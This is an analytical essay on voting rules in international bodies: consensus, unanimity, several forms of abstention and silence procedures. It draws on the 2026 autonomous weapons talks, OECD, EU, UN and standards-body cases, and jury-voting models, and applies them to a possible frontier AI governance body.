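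Raising the threshold from six votes out of ten to eight does not give the impatient state enough reason to comply. It will lose votes less often, but complying after a loss still reduces its payoff by 5. If the six-vote rule was the most valuable one for the members, the higher threshold also reduces the value of future cooperation to less than 4, because the body passes fewer useful decisions. Unanimity solves the problem because no state ever has to carry out a decision it voted against. In this simple version, a body should therefore choose either the majority rule that serves its members best or unanimity, because no threshold in between is both stable and better than unanimity.

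A government that expects the next few years to decide who leads in AI will put little weight on cooperation after that. In the model, this is a low discount factor, which leads to a unanimity rule. The same government might accept majority voting in trade or public health, where it expects to need the other members' cooperation for decades.

The argument is weaker for arms control, because its simple version assumes that states want to follow the rules they vote for. In an arms race, a government may sincerely prefer that everyone hold back, but do best if only the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described after the summit in Spain. A unanimous vote does not remove the temptation to cheat, so even a unanimous body would need a way to check on its members.

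### Who can afford to object

Consensus gives every member the same right to object, but members differ greatly in which decisions they can block without serious consequences. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) showed this for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Van Elteren and Kleshnina write that the formally equal right to object concealed the greater bargaining power of the largest members.

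Steinberg's clearest example is the end of the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations in the mid-1990s. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old trade agreement and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose members had to accept the whole package of new agreements, including intellectual property rules that many developing countries disliked. A country that refused would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Developing countries were never outvoted, but they accepted the package because refusing would have left them worse off.

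Large members could have pushed for weighted votes, but they had reasons to keep consensus. In Steinberg's account, consensus made the results look legitimate and let the large members learn what the others would accept.

In a frontier AI body, a small state that blocked a text the United States wanted might worry about its chip supply or trade. The United States would have much less to fear from blocking a text that a small state wanted. Consensus would therefore protect the most powerful states best, although its defenders often present it as a safeguard for weak ones. Majority voting would give small states more formal influence, but only while the powerful states stayed in the body.

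### Does consensus reduce what a body produces?

There is less comparative evidence than theory. Forethought cites a survey of staff at international organisations, in which consensus rules were associated with lower ratings of how well an organisation solves problems. Ratings were higher for regional organisations, those with independent secretariats and those whose members debated the merits of proposals. The survey measured staff impressions, which may not match what the organisations achieved.

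Blake and Payton found that states choose unanimity more often for security, where agreement is difficult under any rule. Consensus bodies may therefore solve fewer problems partly because their problems are harder, and not only because of their voting rule.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina found that at the consensus-based Antarctic Treaty meetings, 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements led to an adopted text at the same meeting, compared with 38% of proposals for new ones. If the same holds elsewhere, consensus makes it especially hard to agree on subjects like frontier AI, which has few existing rules to revise.

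### The autonomous weapons talks before November 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Many don't need frontier AI, since fairly simple software can recognise a vehicle. But the talks about them are the longest-running test of consensus on any AI subject, and some developer states take part.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework that states adopted in 1980. Its five protocols set limits on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties adopted the most recent protocol in 2003. They decide by consensus and hold a review conference about every five years. The sixth, in 2021, ended without agreement on autonomous weapons after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

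In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so states that disagreed about which they wanted could all accept the wording. In the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch diplomat who presented the mandate to other governments called it a carefully crafted formula.

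The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. But Magnus Løvold writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that American and Russian representatives had deleted or weakened provisions with wide support. His newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

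By then 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are 55% of the convention's 128 parties.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the review conference open negotiations on a sixth protocol. An expert group open to all parties would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. The seven left it to the negotiations to decide which weapons the protocol should ban or restrict. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, then proposed a slower schedule. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that his plan was for 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028,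 with a draft protocol at the end.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. A year earlier the committee had passed a similar but weaker resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

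The vote is less decisive than it looks. At least 35 of the 163 states were not parties to the convention and had no say in Geneva. The resolution called for negotiations on an "instrument" but did not require it to be binding, so a government could support it without wanting a treaty. General Assembly resolutions also do not bind states. By Posner and Sykes's reasoning, states can tolerate majority voting there because a state that loses a vote gives up very little.

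### Six days in Geneva

Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda when the Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference had to cancel several formal meetings, and delegates bargained behind closed doors instead. Two years earlier, Russia had similarly refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other states restricted what observers could do, so the meeting went ahead informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

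Under consensus, then, a state can obstruct the procedure as well as the proposal, without having to defend its view of the proposal. Obstruction also harms undisputed work. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the procedural dispute had kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the existing rules, at a time of rising civilian casualties.

At the start of the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The proposal then weakened step by step, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

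| Time | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
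| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, supporters had given up the guarantee of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped in the next hour and a half. Delegates told one another in the corridors that the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

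Løvold wanted a different result, but other accounts support the central point. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told reporters that some delegations, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The United States had voted against negotiations in October and opposed binding rules in Geneva, but in the detailed account of the last night, Russia made the objections. Because one veto is enough to block a text, any other opponent can keep quiet and let Russia take the blame. The record therefore doesn't show whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock text if Russia had accepted it.

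The final mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. The 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument. Whether the instrument will be binding is still undecided.

Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" because the path to a binding treaty remained open, although António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both views are reasonable, because the mandate keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but they agreed to it only after other states had removed everything that might have committed the two countries to a result.

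### Did consensus cause the result?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, blamed the consensus principle for what he called an empty agreement. Under a simple majority or two-thirds rule instead, the conference would very probably have opened negotiations on a protocol. By September, 70 of the 128 parties had publicly backed negotiations, enough for a simple majority but short of the 86 needed for two-thirds. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) puts the number of supporters of a binding treaty at nearly 100 by November.

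The opposing argument is that a stronger mandate would have led to a treaty without the military powers. A protocol to this convention binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia and the United States did not need a veto. They could have lost the vote in Geneva, declined to join the protocol and carried on developing the weapons. Both had earlier voted against the General Assembly's resolution, and the United States did not sign the military pledge in Spain, although neither was legally binding.

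The consensus rule explains why the mandate is so weak. Successive drafts show the majority giving up one term after another to win over the objectors. But the rule does not explain why they object. The convention's parties also worked by consensus when they banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The rule has not changed, so the difference must lie in the subject or in what the large military powers want.

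Russia spent a week blocking a treaty that it could have refused to join. One plausible reason is that the treaty would have affected Russia even if it stayed out. It would have given other governments and the public a standard for judging Russian weapons, and might have discouraged some states from buying them. If so, Russia was like Estmark in the version of the invented example where an exemption is of little use to it.

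How much a majority vote would have achieved depends on what the treaty is for. Campaigners cite the fighting in Ukraine as one reason for urgency, and a treaty without Russia would not restrain Russian forces there. It could still restrain dozens of other states that might buy or build such weapons. Willing states can also make a treaty outside the convention, as they did on cluster munitions in 2008, two years after Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand joined in a similar proposal in the same forum.

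Supporters of consensus can fairly point out that nobody knows how the military powers would behave if they lost their veto. They might leave the convention, which would confirm the theory that states only respect rules they can block. Or they might stay and bargain harder, because they could no longer stop the text. General Assembly votes are slight evidence against the second possibility, since opponents have no veto there, yet five states voted against in both 2025 and 2026. But those resolutions were not binding, so the opponents had little to gain from negotiating.

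The veto probably deprived the majority of a treaty negotiation in 2027 and 2028, but Russia and the United States were unlikely to join the resulting treaty anyway. For a frontier AI body, the loss could be smaller or larger, depending on whether its rules would be useful without the developer states.

The parties to the convention cannot easily change the consensus rule, because in practice they would need consensus to do so. The new mandate repeats the words "by consensus", so Russia or the United States will be able to block the instrument in 2028, as well as any recommendation that it be binding.

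## How can a member abstain without blocking the others?

A member can abstain without blocking the others if the body's rules do not treat its abstention as an objection. At the weapons conference in Geneva, Russia could either go along with a mandate or stop it. In the OECD and in EU foreign policy, a government in Russia's position can also stay out and let the others proceed.

### The OECD: abstain and be exempt

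The simplest rule is in Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960). Each member has one vote, and the organisation acts by mutual agreement of all its members, so a single vote against stops a proposal. A member can abstain without giving reasons, and its abstention "shall not invalidate the decision or recommendation", which then applies to the other members but not to the abstainer.

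According to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003), members usually abstain instead of voting against a text. This suggests that an exemption satisfies most objectors, though votes against may also be rare because governments withdraw or rewrite the most contested proposals before a vote.

An OECD member can abstain only when a decision is being adopted. A member that votes for a binding decision and later regrets it must persuade the others to change the decision, or leave the OECD on twelve months' notice. But under Article 6, no decision binds a member until it has completed its own constitutional procedures, so a government that votes yes before its parliament has agreed is not yet bound.

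The OECD's founders did not allow members to be exempt from decisions to admit a new country. The Council, in which all members sit, must make these decisions unanimously. It may unanimously agree to permit abstention in a particular case, but the decision then applies to every member, including those that abstained. A country cannot belong to the OECD for some members and not for others. A frontier AI body would face the same difficulty with its budget or the choice of its director, which cannot apply to only some of its members.

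Abstaining does not necessarily save a member money. The OECD divides its general expenses among all members on a scale set by the Council, and a member pays its share whether or not it abstains on a particular text. The Council decides how to fund other spending, so it could charge the cost of a programme only to those taking part. It can also write a decision for volunteers from the start. The OECD's 1977 *Decision of the Council* on dumping radioactive waste at sea, for example, set up a surveillance system for "Participating Countries", the members that chose to take part.

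Article 6 has few safeguards against abuse. It sets no limit on the number of abstentions, so in principle a decision could pass with a few votes in favour and bind only the members who cast them. It also does not specifically prohibit abstaining members from undermining the others, who could appeal only to the convention's general promises to consult and "co-operate closely".

### What this means for the OECD's AI principles

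The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in May 2019, contains five principles for governments to promote, including safety and accountability, and five recommendations on national policy. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. A member that abstained would therefore avoid only that commitment.

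Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the recommendation too. By May 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the EU, compared with 38 OECD members (OECD, 2024). China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the recommendation.

The abstention rule would matter much more if the OECD adopted a binding decision, such as one requiring members to test frontier models before release. The United States could abstain and be exempt, and the decision would not apply to China, which is not a member. The remaining members could still bind themselves, which would cover some companies in Europe and Asia but not the leading American and Chinese ones.

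The OECD also hosts the Global Partnership on AI, through which governments and experts work on joint projects. Its members include countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil. Article 6 lets OECD members abstain from the OECD's own decisions and recommendations without blocking them, but it gives India no such right. India has little need for one while the partnership produces research and advice, since a government can ignore a report or stay out of a project. If the partners wanted to adopt binding rules together, they would have to agree on their own rule for abstention.

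### Two abstentions on tax

In April 1998 the OECD recommended that its members follow guidelines for dealing with tax regimes that drew business away from other countries, and it set up a Forum on Harmful Tax Practices to apply the guidelines (OECD, 1998). Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained, but the guidelines still applied to the other 27 members. Those members were to identify the harmful features of their own regimes, report them and remove them by a fixed timetable (OECD, *Towards Global Tax Co-operation*, 2000).

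The two abstainers still faced scrutiny. Swissinfo's *OECD targets Swiss tax rules* reported that Switzerland was later the only OECD country on the forum's preliminary list for harmful practices. By March 2004, according to Owen (2004) in *Offshore Survey*, governments had abolished or were abolishing 18 of the suspect regimes and had amended another 14, and the OECD had cleared 13 more. Only two regimes were still under discussion, one Swiss and one from Luxembourg.

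Luxembourg's parliament already had proposals before it to change the country's regime. The abstentions may have helped the two countries delay, but both had more to lose than most members and might have held out just as long without a formal exemption. The other members got their guidelines and forum six years earlier than if they had waited for the last two regimes to be settled.

Something similar might happen to a developer state that abstained on a testing rule. The other members could test any of its models that were on sale in their own countries and publish the results. But they could not see models that its companies had not yet released, whereas tax laws are usually public.

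### The EU: abstain, declare and do not obstruct

The European Union has a more elaborate rule, called constructive abstention, for its foreign and security policy, where member states generally decide by unanimity. EUR-Lex's *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)* gives the example of a member that does not want to join the others in condemning a non-EU country. The rule does not apply to legislation, so no government could have used it to opt out of the EU's AI Act.

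Under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, a government that wants an exemption must abstain in the vote and make a formal declaration. If it abstains without the declaration, the decision still passes and binds it. *Making abstention constructive* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2015) describes abstaining without a declaration as silent consent.

After the declaration, the member need not apply the decision but accepts that it commits the Union. The member must also refrain from any action "likely to conflict with or impede" Union action based on the decision, and the other members must respect its position.

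The treaty also limits how many members can do this. A decision fails if the members that have made declarations amount to at least a third of the member states and have at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members, a third is nine. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population, but as three states they could not block a decision this way. Nor could nine small states with less than a third of the population. Any of these states could still vote no. The limit only prevents the Union from acting in the name of all its members when a large part of it has abstained.

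Bouton and colleagues report the view of two legal scholars, Wessel and Böttner, that the duty not to obstruct essentially cancels the right not to apply the decision. How far this is true depends on the decision. If the Union sends a police mission abroad, a member can keep its officers at home without impeding the mission. If the Union bans the export of a product, a member that keeps exporting it defeats the ban. The exemption is more useful when a decision requires members to contribute something than when it requires them to stop doing something. Many proposed rules for frontier AI, such as a ban on releasing untested models, are of the second kind.

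### Kosovo, and arms for Ukraine

Cyprus used constructive abstention in 2008, when the EU decided to send police officers, judges and customs officials to Kosovo, which was about to declare independence from Serbia. Cyprus opposed that independence, partly because it has a breakaway territory of its own in the north. It could have vetoed the mission, which the other 26 members wanted, but it abstained with a declaration and the mission went ahead. The EU budget paid for the mission, so Cyprus contributed to the cost even though it took no part.

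The treaty has a different rule for military operations, which member states pay for directly. A member that has made the declaration need not contribute. In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU agreed to finance €450 million of weapons and €50 million of other supplies for Ukraine. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are neutral, abstained constructively on the weapons. The money came from the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget. Under its rules, a country that stays out of lethal aid pays correspondingly more towards other kinds of aid, so abstaining did not reduce the three countries' total contributions.

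A body can require members that decline to fund one activity to pay more towards another. This is useful because it separates governments that object in principle from those that would like the others to pay. In a frontier AI body, a member that refused on principle to finance the testing of military models could pay more towards the testing of civilian ones.

Constructive abstention has not always kept Hungary from blocking EU decisions. In 2022 Hungary abstained constructively on a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers, which went ahead. The following year it blocked a European Peace Facility payment to governments that had sent Ukraine arms, and demanded that Ukraine remove a Hungarian bank from its list of companies accused of supporting the war. An exemption from the payment would not have got the bank off the list, so Hungary had no reason to accept one.

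The treaty discourages such holdouts to some extent by making a government give its reasons to the other members. The Council can make some foreign policy decisions by qualified majority, a weighted supermajority. A member may prevent the vote by declaring that it opposes the decision for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution with that member. If this fails, the Council can refer the matter to the heads of state and government, who must decide unanimously, so the objector's prime minister or president can still block the decision.

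### The five states under both rules

The five invented states illustrate how the two rules differ. Arland, Belmar and Corvia want the common test for frontier models, Estmark wants to spare its companies the delay, and Delvia mostly objects to the cost. Suppose Arland has 100 million people, Estmark 90 million, Belmar 30 million, Corvia 20 million and Delvia 10 million.

| What Delvia and Estmark do | Under the OECD rule | Under the EU rule |
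| --- | --- | --- |
| Estmark votes no | Fails | Fails |
| Estmark seeks an exemption, Delvia votes yes | Binds all except Estmark | Binds all except Estmark |
| Both seek an exemption | Binds Arland, Belmar and Corvia | Fails |
| Both abstain, but only Estmark makes a declaration | Binds Arland, Belmar and Corvia | Binds all except Estmark |

In the third row, the two abstainers make up 40% of the states and 40% of the population (100 million of 250 million people). Both shares are above a third, so the EU rule stops the test. If Estmark had only 30 million people, the two would have 40 million of 190 million people, or 21%, and the decision would pass.

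Delvia has 4% of the population and no frontier companies, yet it decides whether the test survives under the EU rule. Its easiest way out, shown in the fourth row, is to abstain without a declaration. This records its lack of enthusiasm but leaves it bound by the decision and liable for its share of the testing centre's costs. The OECD rule doesn't offer this option, because any member that abstains on such a decision is exempt from it.

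Estmark's companies go untested in every row, but the rules differ in what Estmark may do afterwards. Under the OECD rule, Article 6 does not prevent it from inviting Arland's companies to move to Estmark and release their models from there. Under the EU rule, Arland could argue that such an invitation impedes the decision, or even that Estmark's own untested releases do. If Estmark expects to lose that argument, it will vote no at the start, and no companies will be tested. A strict duty not to obstruct therefore protects the members that go ahead, but makes an opponent less likely to abstain.

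### The Security Council: abstain and be bound

A substantive UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, the Charter would treat an abstention by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States as a veto. The Council has never consistently read it that way, and the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971 that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. Seven or more abstentions still defeat a resolution, because they leave it short of nine votes.

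A state that abstains in the UN Security Council must still obey a binding resolution and pay its share of any UN costs. To get an exemption, it has to negotiate one into the text. The United States did this in 2005, when the Council referred the situation in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, which the United States had not joined. The resolution passed by 11 votes to none, with the United States, China, Algeria and Brazil abstaining. It shielded personnel from countries outside the court, other than Sudan, from the court's jurisdiction, and stated that the UN would bear none of the costs. An OECD member gets roughly the same result by abstaining.

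A member that abstains also gives up control over how the text is applied. In March 2011 Russia and China abstained on the resolution that authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. They later complained that NATO had used it to help overthrow the Libyan government, and in October they vetoed a draft resolution on Syria. The experience had made both governments more careful about abstaining, and any body that relies on goodwill from states with a veto runs the same risk. A developer state that abstained on an AI text and then disliked how it was applied would probably object the next time.

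Article 27(3) of the Charter also requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions about the peaceful settlement of that dispute. The Council has ignored this clause for decades. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) describes an attempt to revive it after Russia vetoed drafts on its own war in Ukraine. In March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that defines "party to a dispute" and calls on Council members to apply the definition.

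The clause is hard to apply because somebody has to decide who is a party, and the accused state will deny being one. Even if the clause worked, it would not cover sanctions or the use of force, which come under a different chapter of the Charter. A state can also benefit from the veto without using it. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes "pocket" vetoes, where a threat is enough to keep a draft from a vote or to change its content. Nobody counts these systematically, so the number of drafts that permanent members vetoed in 2024 (seven, the most since 1986) understates the veto's effect.

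### Consensus minus one

In January 1992, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a consensus body, decided in Prague that it could act against a member without that member's consent. It could do so only in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments, and only through declarations or other political steps that applied outside the member's territory. It could therefore condemn or exclude a member over its objection, but not send anyone into the country.

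The CSCE used the rule within four months. According to Perry (1998), in *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, a committee of senior officials agreed on 12 May 1992 to make decisions on the Yugoslav crisis without Belgrade's consent until 30 June. The fighting continued, and on 10 July the CSCE barred Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, from its meetings. In a protest that the United Nations circulated, Yugoslavia said the CSCE was turning from a forum for dialogue into one "for accusations and punishment".

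The suspended state lost its seat, but the others still expected it to comply with the CSCE's principles and to pay its contribution, 0.55% of the budget from 1993. It continued to receive documents and could circulate its own. The CSCE was to review the suspension by October 1992, but Yugoslavia did not return until November 2000. The CSCE became the OSCE in 1995. According to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, this is the only time the organization has used the rule.

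The rule is rarely used, partly because of its wording and partly because it overrides only one state, so a second objector can still block a decision. Russia, which Perry counts among Yugoslavia's traditional allies, could have prevented the suspension in 1992. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has faced little risk from the rule because Belarus could object on its behalf.

The suspension also made it harder for the OSCE to work in Serbia and Montenegro. It had sent observers to Kosovo and two other regions, and by 1993 it wanted Belgrade to let those missions resume. In 1998 Belgrade said it would allow them once the suspension ended, but the OSCE wanted the missions back first. Opponents of the suspension told the OSCE that it was criticising a government that wasn't in the room. Supporters replied that lifting the suspension without any change in Belgrade's behaviour would suggest that members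 had little obligation to keep their commitments.

A frontier AI body would risk more by using consensus minus one than the OSCE did, because to learn about unreleased models it would need the cooperation of the states where companies build them. The rule might let the body publish a finding that a member had hidden a serious incident, but it would be a poor way to get inspectors into that member's laboratories.

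### Silence as consent

Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text is adopted unless a member objects in time. Members with doubts can let the deadline pass. Their silence has the same effect as standing aside at a meeting, so they are bound by the text and must pay, just as after an ordinary adoption by consensus.

The UN General Assembly used the silence procedure when the pandemic stopped its meetings in March 2020, and gave members at least 72 hours to object to each draft. A resolution on global solidarity against COVID-19 passed on 2 April. A rival Russian draft, which also criticised unilateral sanctions, failed because several Western governments and others objected. At an ordinary meeting, Russia could have asked for a vote. Under the silence procedure, any one of the 193 members could block a text, so for some months the Assembly needed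 consensus instead of a majority.

In February 2003, NATO's secretary general set a deadline after which planning for the defence of Turkey in case of a war in Iraq would go ahead unless an ally objected. France and Belgium objected, with German support. Six days later, after Belgium and Germany had dropped their opposition, the allies approved the planning in another NATO committee, on which France did not sit. Moving the decision let the allies act despite France's objection, but only because NATO already had a committee without France.

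A silence procedure, which counts a member's silence as agreement, could let an AI body approve a warning about a dangerous model within a day or two. But a small delegation may miss a short deadline or lack anyone able to judge a technical text in time, and its silence would still count as agreement. Longer deadlines for binding texts than for warnings would reduce this problem.

### The standards bodies' test

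The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose technical standards include some for AI, define consensus more loosely, as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must try to reconcile the arguments but need not reach unanimity, so an isolated objector cannot stop the others.

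In the ballot, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. A national standards body that objects for purely commercial or political reasons must therefore give a technical argument for its vote to count.

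The proposal to make Microsoft's office document format a standard tested these rules. It failed in September 2007, with 53% of participating members in favour and 26% of all votes against. Its supporters revised the text, some members changed their votes, and in 2008 it passed with 75% in favour and 14% against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and the two organisations rejected the appeals. The opposition had been sustained, but by then it was too small to block approval. Critics accused Microsoft of encouraging friendly companies to join national committees, a method a large AI company could also use.

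Standards bodies can override objectors because their standards are voluntary. Nobody has to apply a standard unless a law or contract requires it, and national bodies pay their subscriptions whether or not they like a particular text. The test would be much harder to use for a binding AI rule. If the United States or China objected, the chair would have to decide whether that country was an "important part" of the interests concerned, and could hardly say it wasn't.

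### Recording dissent in climate reports

A government that disagrees with a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can register its disagreement and let the report through. The panel's 195 member governments must make every effort to reach consensus on accepting a report. If they cannot, the panel explains the differing views and records them on request. Scientific differences go in the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the record of the meeting. The report binds nobody, and the panel's funding comes mainly from voluntary contributions.

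The United States did something similar in October 2018, when the panel accepted its report on global warming of 1.5°C. The American delegation said that acceptance did not imply endorsement of the report's findings. The panel published the report, and the statement had little effect on how other governments used it.

Governments still bargain over text even though they can record dissent. In 2014 they removed figures from a summary because the figures grouped countries' emissions by income. The authors could have kept the figures and noted the objections, but the meeting had a deadline and the objectors were determined. The figures stayed in the longer underlying report, which governments accept without approving it line by line.

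Recorded dissent would suit the UN's AI panel better than it suits governments negotiating a text, because the panel's experts have less reason than governments to delete a disputed finding. If four experts doubted a claim about the risk of losing control of AI systems, a note on that claim could give their number and reasons, which the general caveat in the panel's first report does not do.

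## Does abstaining improve a decision or hide opposition to it?

Abstaining can improve a decision or hide opposition to it, depending on how the body counts abstentions. If a proposal needs a set number of yes votes and abstaining makes that number harder to reach, members can abstain to convey their doubts, and the body decides better. If silence counts as consent, the other members learn very little from it, and a proposal that several of them dislike can pass. Three economists have modelled abstention as a way to share information, and two mathematicians have modelled it as a way to tolerate a decision one opposes.

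### Why a doubtful member votes yes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimous jury may often convict the innocent and often acquit the guilty, because jurors vote strategically. Many people assume that requiring unanimity makes convicting an innocent defendant less likely. The same reasoning about strategic voting applies to any body that needs every member to vote yes.

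Suppose Arland, Belmar and Corvia, three of the invented states from earlier, must agree unanimously before a company may release a frontier model. All three want to release the model if it is safe and stop it if it is not, and they consider stopping a safe model as bad as releasing an unsafe one. Before testing, they think the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each state runs its own secret test, which is right two times in three, and Corvia's test indicates that the model is unsafe.

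Corvia's vote matters only if the other two vote yes, since otherwise the release fails anyway. If the others vote according to their tests, there are two good results against Corvia's one bad one, and the model is safe with probability two-thirds. Corvia should then ignore its own test and vote yes. But Arland and Belmar can reason the same way, and if members always voted yes after a bad result, a yes would carry no information.

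The members settle somewhere in between. Let *s* be the chance that a member with a bad result votes yes. A member then votes yes with probability (2 + *s*)/3 if the model is safe and (1 + 2*s*)/3 if it is unsafe. Corvia's bad result makes "unsafe" twice as likely as "safe", so Corvia is indifferent between its two votes when

((2 + *s*)/3)² = 2 × ((1 + 2*s*)/3)²

This gives an *s* of about 0.32. Each member votes yes 77% of the time if the model is safe and 55% if it is unsafe. A model passes only if all three vote yes, which happens 46% of the time for a safe model and 16% for an unsafe one. If the members had voted according to their tests, an unsafe model would have passed only 4% of the time.

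### A no that is not a veto

Corvia has no way to say "my test was bad, but I might be wrong". *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) proposes letting members vote yes, no or veto. A proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and enough members vote yes. International bodies usually call this kind of "no" an abstention. If two yes votes out of three are enough, members with good test results vote yes, members with bad results abstain, and the body follows the majority of the tests.

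The table compares the two rules in bodies of three and nine members, using the same tests. The nine-member body needs five yes votes under the veto rule.

| | Unanimity, 3 members | Majority with veto, 3 members | Unanimity, 9 members | Majority with veto, 9 members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe model approved | 46% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Unsafe model approved | 16% | 26% | 22% | 14% |
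| Right decision overall | 65% | 74% | 63% | 86% |

With three members, unanimity does stop more unsafe models, but only by blocking more than half of the safe ones. With nine, it does worse on both counts. Each extra member gives the veto rule another test result to use, while under unanimity it gives a member with a bad result one more reason to think the others know better. (Bouton and colleagues write that unanimity is right about 88% of the time in the three-member case. That appears to be its score relative to the veto rule's, 65 divided by 74.)

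A member that opposes the release for its own reasons, whatever the tests show, will veto it under either rule, so switching to the veto rule does not reduce that member's protection. Bouton and colleagues conclude that no member should object to the switch, even after seeing its own test result.

Consensus does not solve Corvia's problem. In their model it is equivalent to unanimity, because a member can only block a proposal or let it pass, so silence has the same effect as a yes. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes helps, because enough abstentions can then stop a proposal. The OECD's rule has no such minimum, and under the EU's rule only declared abstentions count against a proposal.

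### Three conditions

The advantage disappears when one bad result is enough to justify a veto. Suppose a test flags 55% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result is twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, while a flag is five and a half times as likely for an unsafe model. Two clean results and one flag therefore still leave the model more likely unsafe than safe. Members should then veto whenever their test raises a flag, so both rules lead to the same decision.

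Some tests of frontier models are probably like this. If one tester gets a model to give working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, clean results from other testers offer little reassurance, because those testers may have failed to find the right prompt. The third option is more useful for evidence that is open to interpretation, such as a forecast of how much a model would help an attacker.

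The case for abstention also depends on members being unable to share their results honestly before the vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) showed that unanimity can do better than any other rule if jurors can talk first, or if a jury that disagrees leads to a new trial. Talking first works only if members have very similar preferences, and holding new trials may mean voting on the same proposal repeatedly. Bouton and colleagues reply that diplomats often cannot share what they know because they lack time, hold classified information or have interests to protect. In March 1994, several governments and officials had alarming intelligence about preparations for the Rwandan genocide, but the Security Council did not have it when it took key decisions. Developer states would have similar reasons to keep quiet about tests of their own companies' models.

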